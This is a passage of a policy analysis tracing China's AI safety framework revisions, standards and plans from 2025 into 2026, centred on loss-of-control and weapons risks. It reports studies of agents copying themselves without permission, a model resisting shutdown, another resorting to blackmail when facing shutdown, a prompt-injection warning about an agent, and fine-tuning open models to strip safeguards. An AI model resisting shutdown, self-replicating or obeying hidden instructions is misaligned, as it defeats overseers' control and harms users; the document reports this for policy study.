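The drafters gave technical reasons for the revision. According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), they wrote in the preface that AI had advanced "beyond expectation" in a year. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had made AI much more capable, and small, efficient open models had made it easier to deploy. The drafters had a famous Chinese example in DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January that anyone could download. They could have updated their list of risks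 without hearing any new argument about national security.

### The two texts side by side

Framework 2.0 keeps the general structure of Framework 1.0, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, an analysis by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The table compares the passages that matter most for frontier risk.

| Subject | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) |
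|---|---|---|
| Principles | Four, on prudence, agile governance, joining technology with management, and openness | A fifth, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control |
| AI escaping control | AI may acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people | Much the same list, but now after a sudden "leap" in intelligence |
| Where that risk appears | Ethical risks | "Derivative" risks, a new class for effects on society and the environment |
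| Weapons | AI may help non-experts make and use weapons of mass destruction | People may lose control over knowledge of such weapons, and terrorists may obtain it |
| Training data | Developers should exclude sensitive data on such weapons | The same advice |
| Open models | Flaws may pass from a foundation model to models built on it | Criminals may also find it easier to train "malicious models" |
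| Emergency controls | Efficient emergency measures in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors | Circuit breakers and one-click control for extreme situations |
| Human decisions | Users in sensitive sectors should keep AI under human control | People should keep the final decision at critical stages of AI systems |
| Grading | Grade AI systems by features, functions and uses | Also grade risks by intelligence, application and scale |
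| Safety guidelines | Separate advice for developers, providers and users | Advice for each stage from research to use |

Several of these passages expand on what the committee had already written, and the advice on training data has hardly changed. The new principle is a larger change because it is the first to single out a danger, whereas the four older ones describe ways of governing.

### A principle and a "leap"

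TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) words the principle as 可信应用、防范失控. The second half means "guard against loss of control". In 2024 the committee had put this danger last in its list of risks, where a reader could easily have missed it. The principle, by contrast, applies to the whole document.

The drafters made preventing loss of control a principle but did not move the risk into a security category. It now belongs to the class of derivative risks, together with unemployment and data centres' electricity use, so its formal classification stayed closer to ethics and social policy than to national defence.

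Framework 1.0 listed what an uncontrollable AI might do but not how it might become able to do it. Framework 2.0 adds that nobody can rule out sudden "leaps" in AI's intelligence, which it calls "beyond-expectation". Its preface describes the past year's progress in almost the same words. Framework 2.0 does not say what would cause a leap, whereas the 2021 paper by Gao Wen's group expected AI to speed up its own development.

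If AI improves gradually, a regulator can test each new model and tighten the rules when the results get worse. If it improves suddenly, earlier tests may be a poor guide to what the new system can do, so safeguards need to be in place beforehand.

Some of the listed behaviour may occur without a leap. According to AI Safety in China, researchers at Shanghai AI Lab tested in 2025 whether AI agents would copy themselves without permission. In one scenario, a surge of traffic gave the agent a practical reason to make copies. In another, the agent faced a cut in its computing resources. The researchers recorded whether the agent recognised that it needed to act, formed an intention to copy itself, succeeded, and checked that the copy had achieved its purpose.

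More than half of the 21 language models the researchers tested showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The researchers had designed the situations to encourage this behaviour, and an agent copying itself to cope with a busy server is far less serious than one seizing power from humanity. Still, developers can already test for one of the dangers that the drafters place in the future.

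### Human decisions and emergency stops

A new appendix sets out fundamental principles for trustworthy AI, and human control comes first. It calls for a control system "at critical stages" so that people keep "the final decision-making authority". Framework 1.0 had made a similar demand only of users in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors. The appendix extends that demand to trustworthy AI in general, which brings it closer to the science ministry committee's 2021 norm that AI should always remain under human control. The principle could be broad or narrow, depending on who decides which stages are critical.

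The framework suggests circuit breakers and one-click control for emergencies. A circuit breaker usually cuts a system off automatically once some measurement passes a limit, which suits failures that happen too fast for people to follow. One-click control lets a person stop the system with a single action if something looks wrong, even when no measurement has passed its limit.

Both are more concrete than the "emergency management and control measures" of 2024. But like those measures, they are weak against a model that has already copied itself elsewhere, and they would do little about a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

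### Weapons knowledge and open models

The weapons passage uses "loss of control" in a different sense. Its title refers to losing control over "knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The danger is that people can no longer control who obtains the knowledge, even if the AI does exactly what its user asks. A security official could therefore support a principle about preventing loss of control while thinking only of terrorists.

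The drafters explain that developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include the basic science behind these weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up documents and draws on them for its answer. Extremists could use both the model's training knowledge and the retrieved documents to learn how to design, make and use weapons. Sheehan and Singer say this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge.

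That explanation suggests that the main remedy, filtering the training data, is weak. TC260 had already advised filtering in 2024, but it leaves in the basic science that medical researchers also need and does not affect what a model can look up later. Chinese researchers were working on ways to remove knowledge from a finished model. AI Safety in China describes a method from Peking University and Tsinghua that erases information from a model's internal states and is meant to prevent even retraining from restoring it. The researchers tested it partly on questions about hazardous knowledge.

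Framework 2.0 also changed the description of who is in danger. TC260 (2024) had said that such misuse could pose serious risks to "national security, economic security, and public health security". The warning in Framework 2.0 is more detailed and describes a problem for every country. The passage Jiang quotes refers to weaker arms control regimes and greater risks to peace and security in "all regions". It does not mention national security, although weapons of mass destruction are the frontier risk that fits that term most easily.

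According to Sheehan and Singer, Framework 2.0 also contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Framework 1.0 warned that flaws could spread when developers built on an existing model, but it also recommended open-source AI as a way to make the supply chain more secure. Framework 2.0 adds the risk of deliberate misuse. A criminal can download a model and train it further to remove its safeguards, and the original developer cannot take the model back.

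The drafters propose only better assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models in response to this. Sheehan and Singer find that unsatisfying, and it hardly addresses a criminal who wants the model to be dangerous. Researchers in China were studying more direct defences. A group at South China University of Technology trained a model to answer dangerous requests with harmless but irrelevant text, such as instructions for making coffee when someone asks how to build a bomb. If an attacker then tries to retrain the model for harmful purposes, it loses much of its general ability to follow instructions. A drafter who wanted to protect open models without restricting them could have cited such work.

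Restricting open-source models would have burdened many leading Chinese developers, which publish their models, but some legal scholars were willing to consider it. In an article in *Science* that autumn, the lead drafters of two unofficial Chinese AI laws wrote with staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek that Chinese rules exempt open-source models. According to AI Safety in China, they noted possible "extreme risks" from misuse of such models and suggested "a more cautious approach" at the frontier.

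### Grading risks by intelligence

Unlike Framework 1.0, Framework 2.0 ranks risks by severity, using five levels from low to "extremely serious". To choose a level, a regulator considers how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Framework 2.0 asks the regulators of each sector to adapt the method to their own field.

Intelligence is the most useful of the three factors for frontier safety, because it lets a regulator treat a very capable model as risky even when its use is ordinary. If a regulator gives scale much weight, however, a laboratory's most advanced model might receive a lower risk grade than a popular but simple chatbot, because it may have only a few dozen users before its release. Loss of control could begin during that period.

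Sheehan and Singer describe the method as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", but TC260 soon followed up on it. Ten days after releasing the framework, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for classifying and grading AI risks.

### How much of the list concerns frontier risk

By a rough count, three of the 26 risks in Framework 1.0 are frontier dangers: misuse of dual-use technology for weapons, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and AI that escapes human control. Thirteen concern data, content or social order. Five of these are about data, from illegal collection to leaks by careless staff. Four are about false or prohibited content and its influence on what people believe, and four are about accidents, crime, discrimination and social change. The remaining ten are mostly technical faults, such as invented facts and hidden backdoors, but one is about foreign export restrictions.

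Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in Framework 2.0. Weapons knowledge and runaway AI are clearly frontier risks. Cyberattacks are another, and the training of malicious models is a possible fourth, so frontier risks make up between a tenth and a seventh of the list.

Most of the new topics are social. The drafters warn that AI could reduce the demand for labour, strain supplies of electricity, land and water, and weaken people's ability to learn and create. They also mention the ethics of biological research and emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots. Data, content and social order probably make up more than half of the list, counting both old and new entries.

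Loss of control is the only danger with a principle of its own, so a count of entries understates the change. But prominence in a non-binding document is a poor guide to what regulators will enforce. Sheehan and Singer point out that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules, and do not expect that to change. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority for governance soon after the release because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

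### How Wang and Hong explained the change

Wang Yingchun's commentary for the CAC's website interpreted the new principle as a shift in the main aim of AI governance, from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. Wang called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance. According to Jiang, Wang also said the framework should hold the bottom line of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

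Earlier advocates had usually chosen between these concerns according to their audience. The scientists at Ditchley and Beijing appealed to the interests of humanity, while Lu Chuanying told Party readers that existential risk belonged on the national security agenda. Wang put the state, society and humanity into a single "bottom line", a term Party officials already use for worst-case planning. This meant he did not have to say which should come first if they conflicted, for example if protecting humanity required China to show its most advanced models to foreign inspectors.

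Wang also wrote that the new class of derivative risks went beyond familiar subjects such as harmful content and "cognitive confrontation". He wanted AI governance to also cover the structure of society, scientific research and human survival. In effect, he was telling the regulator's readers that AI *anquan* meant more than controlling online speech. The CAC published the argument, which suggests that it found the wording acceptable but does not show that its leaders shared Wang's priorities.

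Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who specialises in cybersecurity, said that the new principle should keep AI's development "safe, reliable and controllable". He described the danger as runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development. Earlier uses of Xi's formula had often left open whether it covered human control over AI, but Hong's explanation clearly included it.

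Hong considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates. In a passage that Sheehan and Singer translate, he wrote that it brought existential risks "into policy considerations", and gave weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI behaviour as examples. That somewhat overstates what was new, because both dangers were in Framework 1.0, which Concordia AI had already described as giving frontier risks "substantial treatment". In 2025 the drafters added a principle, a fuller explanation of the dangers and some more specific measures.

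Sheehan and Singer treat such commentaries as useful but imperfect guides to how officials will apply the text. They add their own inference that an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. This gives the leadership a reason to worry about runaway AI even if it cares mainly about its own rule. Wang did not make this argument, but his bottom line is compatible with it.

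### Readers at home and abroad

Foreign governments might dismiss the new principle if Chinese officials wrote it mainly to impress them, and there are some grounds for suspecting this. The framework refers to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, calls for countries to share information about AI threats and has an official English translation. A CNCERT/CC official said it should help build a cross-border model of governance. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) presented it to English-language readers of *Science and Technology Daily* as a contribution to international cooperation. Even Hong, in his commentary, praised the framework for following international practice on labelling AI-generated content and for offering a "China solution".

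Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the audience is mainly domestic. They point out that within four months of the first version's release, TC260 had published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and that by autumn 2025 some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect. The venue also supports their case, since officials presented Framework 2.0 at Cybersecurity Week, an event for Chinese agencies and companies, rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week. At the UN, China announced a different initiative, on using AI for economic development.

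Geopolitechs expects China to rely on a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization for diplomacy while the CAC concentrates on regulation at home. This fits Sheehan and Singer's argument fairly well, although Geopolitechs also describes the second version as a move "from a domestic focus to an international presence", which at first seems to contradict them.

Their case is strongest for labelling and risk grading, where domestic standards followed quickly, and weaker for loss of control. On 22 September, a week after releasing the framework, TC260 issued guidelines on how AI companies should handle emergencies. The guidelines cover harmful content, data leaks and attacks on AI systems, and require companies to prepare response teams and report serious incidents. According to AI Safety in China, they refer only briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks and do not mention loss of control.

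## 2025 to spring 2026: what reached standards, plans and law

Framework 2.0 made guarding against loss of control a principle in September 2025, but companies were not legally required to follow it. Sheehan and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), thought the framework might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Official guidelines and plans from the following months, and some from earlier in 2025, included monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, but seldom mentioned loss of control or AI-assisted weapons. The standards that companies had the strongest reasons to follow dealt mainly with content.

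| Text | Force | Closest passage to frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Draft AI security standards system, January 2025 | Plan for writing standards | Covers ethical risks, where Framework 1.0 had put loss of control |
| Three standards on generative AI, April 2025 | Voluntary in name, required in practice | None |
| Emergency response guidelines, September 2025 | Guidance | Brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks |
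| Revised Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | Law, but without new duties for developers | Risk monitoring and safety oversight |
| Arms control white paper, November 2025 | Statement of policy | AI and dual-use chemicals |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Sets goals for government | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Priorities for TC260's AI standards, April 2026 | Work plan | Agent safety |
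| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Policy guidance | "Safe and controllable" as the first principle |

### What happened to frontier risk in the standards

In January 2025 TC260 published a draft plan for the standards it would need to carry out Framework 1.0, and took comments until 21 February. SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025) reports that the plan matched standards to each of the framework's seven groups of risk. TC260 had already published 12 recommended national standards on AI security, along with a technical document and three sets of guidelines. It was working on seven more standards, six recommended and one mandatory. The plan also provided for standards on testing and evaluation, according to MLex's *China releases draft AI security-standards framework for public consultation* (2025).

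This left a little room for the standards to cover loss of control. The framework listed it among its ethical risks, but TC260 could have covered that group by writing only about bias. According to AI Safety in China, TC260 had still not updated the plan by April 2026, seven months after Framework 2.0 appeared.

The drafters also lacked an agreed definition of loss of control. Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, CISS, found that Chinese writing had no established definition of the term for AI. Its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) distinguishes two meanings. In the first, a system fails to work according to its rules or people's wishes. In the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. An ordinary software fault could fit the first meaning, but frontier-risk advocates mainly worry about the second. A standard would need a more precise definition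 than either, because a tester has to decide whether a model has passed.

China's first three national standards on generative AI security set exact requirements on other subjects. The Standardization Administration of China released the final versions on 25 April 2025, and they took effect in November. They include the list of 31 risks that begins with violations of "core socialist values". Developers have to look for these risks when they filter training data, fine-tune a model, monitor users' prompts and check its answers. They also need at least 200 fine-tuning examples for each risk.

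The standards are officially only "recommended", but AI Safety in China (2025) explains that a company can hardly refuse to follow them, because it has to submit evidence such as keyword lists and test questions when it registers a service.

TC260's technical document of February 2024 mentioned frontier risks, including AI that helps make biological or chemical weapons. The drafters removed this passage when they turned the document into a draft national standard, and did not restore it in the final standard.

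They may have thought that companies had no reliable way to test for such dangers, or that the dangers were too remote to include in a registration procedure. Either way, the reference to frontier risk disappeared when the text gained force. This is strong evidence against the idea that naming a danger in a guidance document will gradually lead to a duty to address it.

### Emergency plans for familiar emergencies

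TC260's emergency guidelines of September 2025 were a "practice guide", the committee's lightest kind of document. In the preface to a later draft guide, TC260 describes such guides as technical documents that spread knowledge of cybersecurity standards and offer practical guidance.

Under the guidelines, a company grades an incident at one of four levels, based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The example for the highest level is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. A mass leak of sensitive personal data is one level below.

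If an AI agent copied itself to an outside server but did no immediate damage, the company would have no category for the event and would probably treat it as a cyberattack. The company might also give the event a low grade, because no customer had lost service or money. The guidelines do list an AI system that shares hacking techniques, but they class this as a content problem, together with illegal information.

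Some of the procedures would still be useful in a more serious emergency. Companies are supposed to monitor their models' inputs, outputs and parameters in real time, hold drills, and suspend a service or retrain a model if necessary. AI Safety in China expects this work to build capacity that companies could later use against frontier risks. That is plausible, since a trained response team and a contact at the regulator would help in either case, but someone would first have to tell the team what signs of frontier risk to look for.

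### Law and arms control

On 28 October 2025, the national legislature passed the first revision of the 2017 Cybersecurity Law, adding an article on AI. Article 20 commits the state to support research, data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight. The article is in a chapter on what the state will support and promote, so it creates no new duties for developers. It also does not mention the use of AI for cyberattacks, the frontier risk closest to the law's subject.

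The article was part of a change in how the government planned to legislate. The State Council's 2025 plan no longer mentioned a draft AI law, only "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI". Zhang Linghan, who led one group of scholars that drafted a model AI law, argued in *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily* that the approach was evolving and had not stalled. She suggested that the government could add provisions on AI to laws it was already revising, such as the road traffic law, and work towards a comprehensive law later.

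This method suits self-driving cars, which already have a traffic law to fit into. It is less suitable for loss of control, because China has no existing law about machines that resist correction. Advocates of a legal duty on loss of control therefore depend more than most on a general AI law.

The State Council's arms control white paper of 27 November 2025 described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". According to AI Safety in China, it was probably the first policy document issued directly by the central government to single out these risks. The white paper also called for human control of weapon systems, "safe, reliable and controllable" military uses of AI, and efforts to reduce the risk of proliferation.

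But the white paper also has sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues, and none of them mentions risks from AI. China had recently hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and the government may have wanted to publicise it. If so, the emphasis on chemicals is weak evidence of which weapons worried officials most. White papers explain a government's position and do not regulate companies, so this one did not require Chinese developers to run any new tests.

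### The Five-Year Plan

Five-year plans influence budgets, regulators' agendas and officials' careers, so a passage in one carries more weight than a guideline from TC260. The 15th plan, for 2026 to 2030, appeared at the annual meetings of the legislature and the main political advisory body in March 2026. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30 mentions of AI in it. The previous plan mentioned AI safety technology only briefly, while the new one covers safety and governance in several sections.

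The new plan calls for managing risks throughout the life of an AI system, with "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". This closely follows Xi's words at the April 2025 Politburo study session. The plan also calls for strengthening the existing algorithm registration and security assessments.

All of these measures could apply to loss of control, but the only risks the planners name as examples are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches". They pay more attention to jobs, with provisions for retraining and for monitoring AI's effects on employment. The planners have reason to avoid a detailed list of dangers in a plan meant to last five years. General wording leaves room for later rules on frontier risk, but it also lets a ministry meet its goals without addressing that risk.

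The plan also calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". The Chinese term for AGI can mean a more modest kind of general-purpose AI, and "exploring" does not suggest urgency. Still, the state was encouraging research towards the kind of system that worried Gao Wen's group in 2021, and the plan does not mention their worry.

The National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning body, was slightly more definite in its annual report. It promised to speed up work on "an AI safety risk prevention and control framework", whereas in its 2025 report it had only mentioned integrating safety and ethics into AI research and use. The government's work report included a call for better AI governance for the first time. Both documents set tasks for officials, but neither set a limit that developers' models must not cross.

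Some delegates were more explicit. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI with superhuman abilities and wide permissions could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. He wanted to use AI for defence, which companies like his can sell. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed that several departments share an emergency system for AI and hold regular drills.

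### Binding rules on other subjects

Regulators did issue binding rules on AI in April 2026. One set required universities, research institutes and companies to have ethics committees review AI projects before work began, and some high-risk projects also needed an expert review. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the industry ministry and nine other bodies removed that phrase. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), much would depend on the standards that CAICT and another institute planned to write for the reviewers.

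This rule offers the clearest opportunity of any issued that spring to stop a dangerous experiment before it starts. It continues the ethics reviews that the science ministry introduced in 2023. An advocate could use it without describing the experiment as a threat to the state.

The CAC and four other agencies also regulated AI companions, chatbots that offer continuous emotional interaction. Their draft had required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user was considering suicide. The final rules replaced this with "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. Companies would have found it hard to provide manual takeover for very large numbers of users. They could make the same objection to any rule that required people to supervise millions of AI agents.

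### Zhou Bowen's working group

TC260 had handled AI through a group that also covered other new technologies, including quantum computing. On 20 March 2026 it set up a separate AI Safety Working Group, which would draft many of China's AI safety standards. Its chair was Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, who in 2024 had publicly called for more attention to safety.

The vice-chairs come from four bodies with very different interests: the emergency response centre that organised the drafting of Framework 2.0, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, where a researcher had drawn attention to loss of control in 2024. Concordia AI, which works on frontier risk, joined as a member and could now take part in drafting standards.

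At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise one another's test results. On 4 April TC260 published six priorities for 2026:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications;
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is;
- humanlike interactive services;
- AI agents;
- guardrails, which are safeguards that check or block what a model does;
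- data security and personal information.

None of the six is specifically about loss of control or weapons. Those on grading, agents and guardrails could each cover these risks, depending on what the drafters write. The committee had only just begun. TC260's list reflected the most immediate demands, and a popular new agent had made one of them urgent.

That agent was OpenClaw, which spread quickly in China in early 2026. Because agents act through other software, their mistakes can do more damage than a chatbot's wrong answer. The emergency response centre warned in March that hidden instructions on a web page could make OpenClaw leak data, and that the agent might misinterpret what its user wanted.

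TC260 then published a 90-page report on agents that identified 11 security threats. Most were practical, such as data leaks, tools used without permission and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also recommended limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene while it is running. These measures would help against loss of control even if TC260 had simpler failures in mind, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. TC260's researchers proposed eight new standards and wanted six of them within a year or two.

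### The guidelines on AI agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) says the guidelines were meant to support the government's "AI plus" programme, which promotes the use of AI throughout the economy. Their first basic principle is that agents should remain "safe and controllable", according to the Shanghai Weekly Bulletin (2026). The others call for orderly regulation, innovation and practical use.

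People might need to stop an agent, so "controllable" has a more technical meaning in the guidelines than in a document about chip supplies. But the guidelines also had an ambitious economic purpose. Caixin Global's *China issues guidelines to standardize AI agent development* (2026) links them to a target of 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and agents by 2027. A summary from the University of Hong Kong lists 19 priority areas for using agents, including energy, health care, the courts and banking.

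Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes the document as "high-level opinions" that prepare for China's first policy framework devoted to agents. In China, such opinions set goals for other officials. Companies would learn what "controllable" required of them only from later rules and standards, probably including those from Zhou's group.

### Why CAICT gave loss of control a lower priority

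CAICT gave the clearest official reason for putting other risks first in a 58-page report of 24 November 2025. Its method for setting priorities uses three variables: how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. AI Safety in China gives several of its results:

- Serious and likely harms that current systems already cause have high priority.
- Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries have medium priority, because they are likely and the technology is mature, but the harm is relatively low.
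- Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI have medium-to-low priority. The harm would be very severe, but CAICT considers it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature.
- Risks from uses that are still at the proof-of-concept stage can have low priority.

In these examples, likelihood and maturity together outweigh severity, since a leaking chatbot ranks above a possible catastrophe. Likelihood and maturity also overlap, because a technology that barely exists is unlikely to cause harm soon. The method therefore in effect counts the remoteness of AGI twice.

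Ranking risks by their present maturity may be reasonable for a regulator with limited staff, as long as risks grow slowly enough for it to revise the list in time. But Framework 2.0 warns that AI's intelligence might make a sudden "leap", and this ranking would move loss of control up the list only after the leap had happened. CAICT partly answers this objection by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation for such risks.

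CAICT itself acknowledged another weakness in a separate report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research Report on AI Safety Governance", 2026), where it wrote that the probability of incidents such as the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate. Without an estimate of that probability, the method gives no clear answer for the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

The same report says that governance around the world has moved from broad risks towards the particular problems that hold back industry. Its four authors included people from the industry and public security ministries, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. On loss of control, they cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84 per cent of trials when it faced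 shutdown. The institute's staff were familiar with the problem, so giving it a lower priority was evidently a judgement about timing.

CAICT put much more work into cyberattacks. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated two as high risk and nine as medium risk. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could cause real harm without changes. These results measure a frontier risk in Chinese models and support the institute's view that cyber misuse was more pressing. Its November report does not discuss CBRN weapons, though CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance.

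Three months later, on 10 February 2026, CAICT released a broader version of its AI Safety Benchmark. Version 2.0 covers loss of control, deception, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year included only some of the benchmark's subjects, and according to AI Safety in China, it was unclear when CAICT would test for the rest. Companies volunteer for the tests and receive certificates, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) notes that CAICT has kept most of its published results anonymous. A developer with a worrying model could therefore avoid the tests or keep its name out of the results.

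### AI as an aid to state security

Some security scholars were more interested in what AI could do for the state. In *AI Empowerment of National Security*, Zhu Qichao argues that China should use AI throughout its national security system. Zhu heads a strategy think tank at the National University of Defense Technology. His article appeared in 2025 in the academic edition of *People's Tribune*, which also published Lu Chuanying's essay on existential risk.

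Both men could draw on the Third Plenum's decision, which called for oversight of AI safety and also for technology that strengthens national security. Zhu starts from the passage on technology. He says that existing research treats AI either as a tool for security work or as a threat, and that neither view is enough. But most of his article is about AI's uses in intelligence analysis, border surveillance, military command and the protection of infrastructure. Many of his examples are American, including exercises in which AI helped cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from hours to less than a minute.

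Zhu warns that people may be unable to explain an AI system's decision, that groups of agents may behave in unexpected ways, and that it may become unclear which official is accountable. His first recommendation is for China to control its own chips and algorithms. He also recommends research on explainable AI, a list of restricted uses in core areas of national security, and talks with the United States.

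Zhu's conclusions on military command are at odds with Lu's. Lu warned against opaque AI in nuclear command, whereas Zhu presents faster decisions as an advantage and describes AI as already a "decision-making subject" in tasks such as blocking cyberattacks and deploying troops. An official who accepts that AI is vital to national security could agree with Zhu and give it more authority.

Cybersecurity specialists often reached a similar conclusion. Han Honggui, a computer science dean in Beijing, warned in the Central Party School's newspaper that AI-driven attacks would overwhelm slow, manual defences. According to AI Safety in China, Han's proposals were mostly about using AI to defend networks and did little to restrict its misuse. This may well be good cybersecurity advice, but it leads to more powerful AI in sensitive systems, where a loss of control would do more damage.

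### A warning from CICIR and a proposal to pause AI

In an interview in late 2025, CICIR's Li Yan warned that people could lose control of advanced AI systems that learn by themselves, a danger the CICIR essay of December 2024 had not explicitly discussed. She noted that the UN secretary-general had compared this danger to a pandemic.

She also warned about strategic misjudgement. Rapid technological change makes it harder for great powers to know what their rivals can do, and if they have no good way to manage a crisis, a misjudgement could grow into a confrontation that neither side can control.

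In the same interview, Li accused the United States of using AI for cognitive warfare, loosening regulation at home and trying to contain China's rise. Her remarks show that a security scholar could regard America as a hostile competitor and still see loss of control as a danger to both countries. But this was one expert's view, and it did not commit CICIR or any ministry to act.

In an essay of late 2025, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed that the State Council should be able to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. He called this a legal "safety valve" and wanted strict conditions on its use to prevent abuse. The essay cites leading AI scientists who warn that a misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival.

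He considers the existing rules fragmented and unclear about who is responsible. He opposes developing AI first and regulating it later, because AI's risks can spread through whole systems. He therefore wants a comprehensive law first, and the power to suspend AI as a further step.

The power would fill a gap, since the emergency guidelines cover how a company suspends its own service but do not authorize the State Council to halt a training run. It would be difficult to define when the government could use it. If the government must wait for proof that a system threatens human survival, it may act too late, but a looser test would let it stop a company for political or commercial reasons. Officials would also need to know what was happening inside a laboratory before it released a model.

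A World Internet Conference report that Zeng Yi co-led made a similar proposal for international emergencies, under which countries would agree on procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting a model's deployment when they identified a catastrophic risk. The CAC organises the conference, but the official accounts of the main sessions in November 2025 hardly mentioned AI and did not discuss AI safety.

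In early 2026 Zhou's academy outlined a new version of its model AI law, which would require developers to monitor and prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law also called for legal rules on extreme risks. A third group, at Nanjing University, published a shorter draft in April. Zhou admitted that Chinese lawyers disagreed about whether a comprehensive law was needed. Two articles in state media that month argued that conditions were "not ripe" for one and that it would be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly.

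## 2026: leaders and the security ministry speak of losing control

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Chinese officials had warned about AI-assisted hacking for years, but now they could point to a particular model that an American company controlled. In July Xi Jinping publicly raised a different danger, that people could lose control of AI.

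These dangers call for different precautions. A hostile user could use a model like Mythos against China, so the obvious defences are better cybersecurity and an equally capable Chinese model. But building a more capable Chinese model could increase the danger of a system escaping control.

### The reaction to Mythos

*Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" in June and said China could not leave it in American hands alone. Zhou wanted China to develop a rival model. A company like 360 would probably gain from such a project, but his argument has some force, because defenders without such a model may find flaws in their own software later than attackers who have one.

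The nuclear comparison is weaker because a nuclear deterrent works by threatening retaliation, and governments often cannot tell who carried out a cyberattack. A Chinese equivalent of Mythos would protect China mainly by finding flaws before an attacker did. It would also be another dangerous model that criminals could steal or its developers could lose control of.

On 16 June an essayist in *People's Daily* called AI a "key variable" reshaping the boundaries of national security. According to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Mythos put AI safety back on the agenda between China and the United States.

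The news agency AFP reported in September that the hacking ability of the best models was making Beijing see AI's dangers "in a new light". According to the story, which Hürriyet Daily News ran as *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, policymakers had until then concentrated on immediate problems such as deepfakes and child safety. That understates their earlier concern, since in 2023 the minister of state security had called an attack on critical infrastructure the greatest hidden risk. But the threat had become more specific. A small team in California said it had used AI to build a self-spreading program that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, which much of China uses for messages and payments.

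### Chen Yixin in April and Li Qiang in June

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published another essay in *Qiushi* on 15 April. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists the six kinds of threat he identified. Five match the struggles against subversion, hegemony, separatism, terrorism and espionage in his 2024 article. The sixth, a technology contest between great powers, was not on the 2024 list.

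Chen drew his examples from the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, where AI had helped combine intelligence, recognise targets and support decisions. He wrote that this showed AI's "tremendous impact" on future warfare and human civilisation. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) connects the essay with Beijing's concern that AI could change the balance of power. Trivium China thinks the war made Beijing more eager to be self-reliant in technology and to use AI in its own forces.

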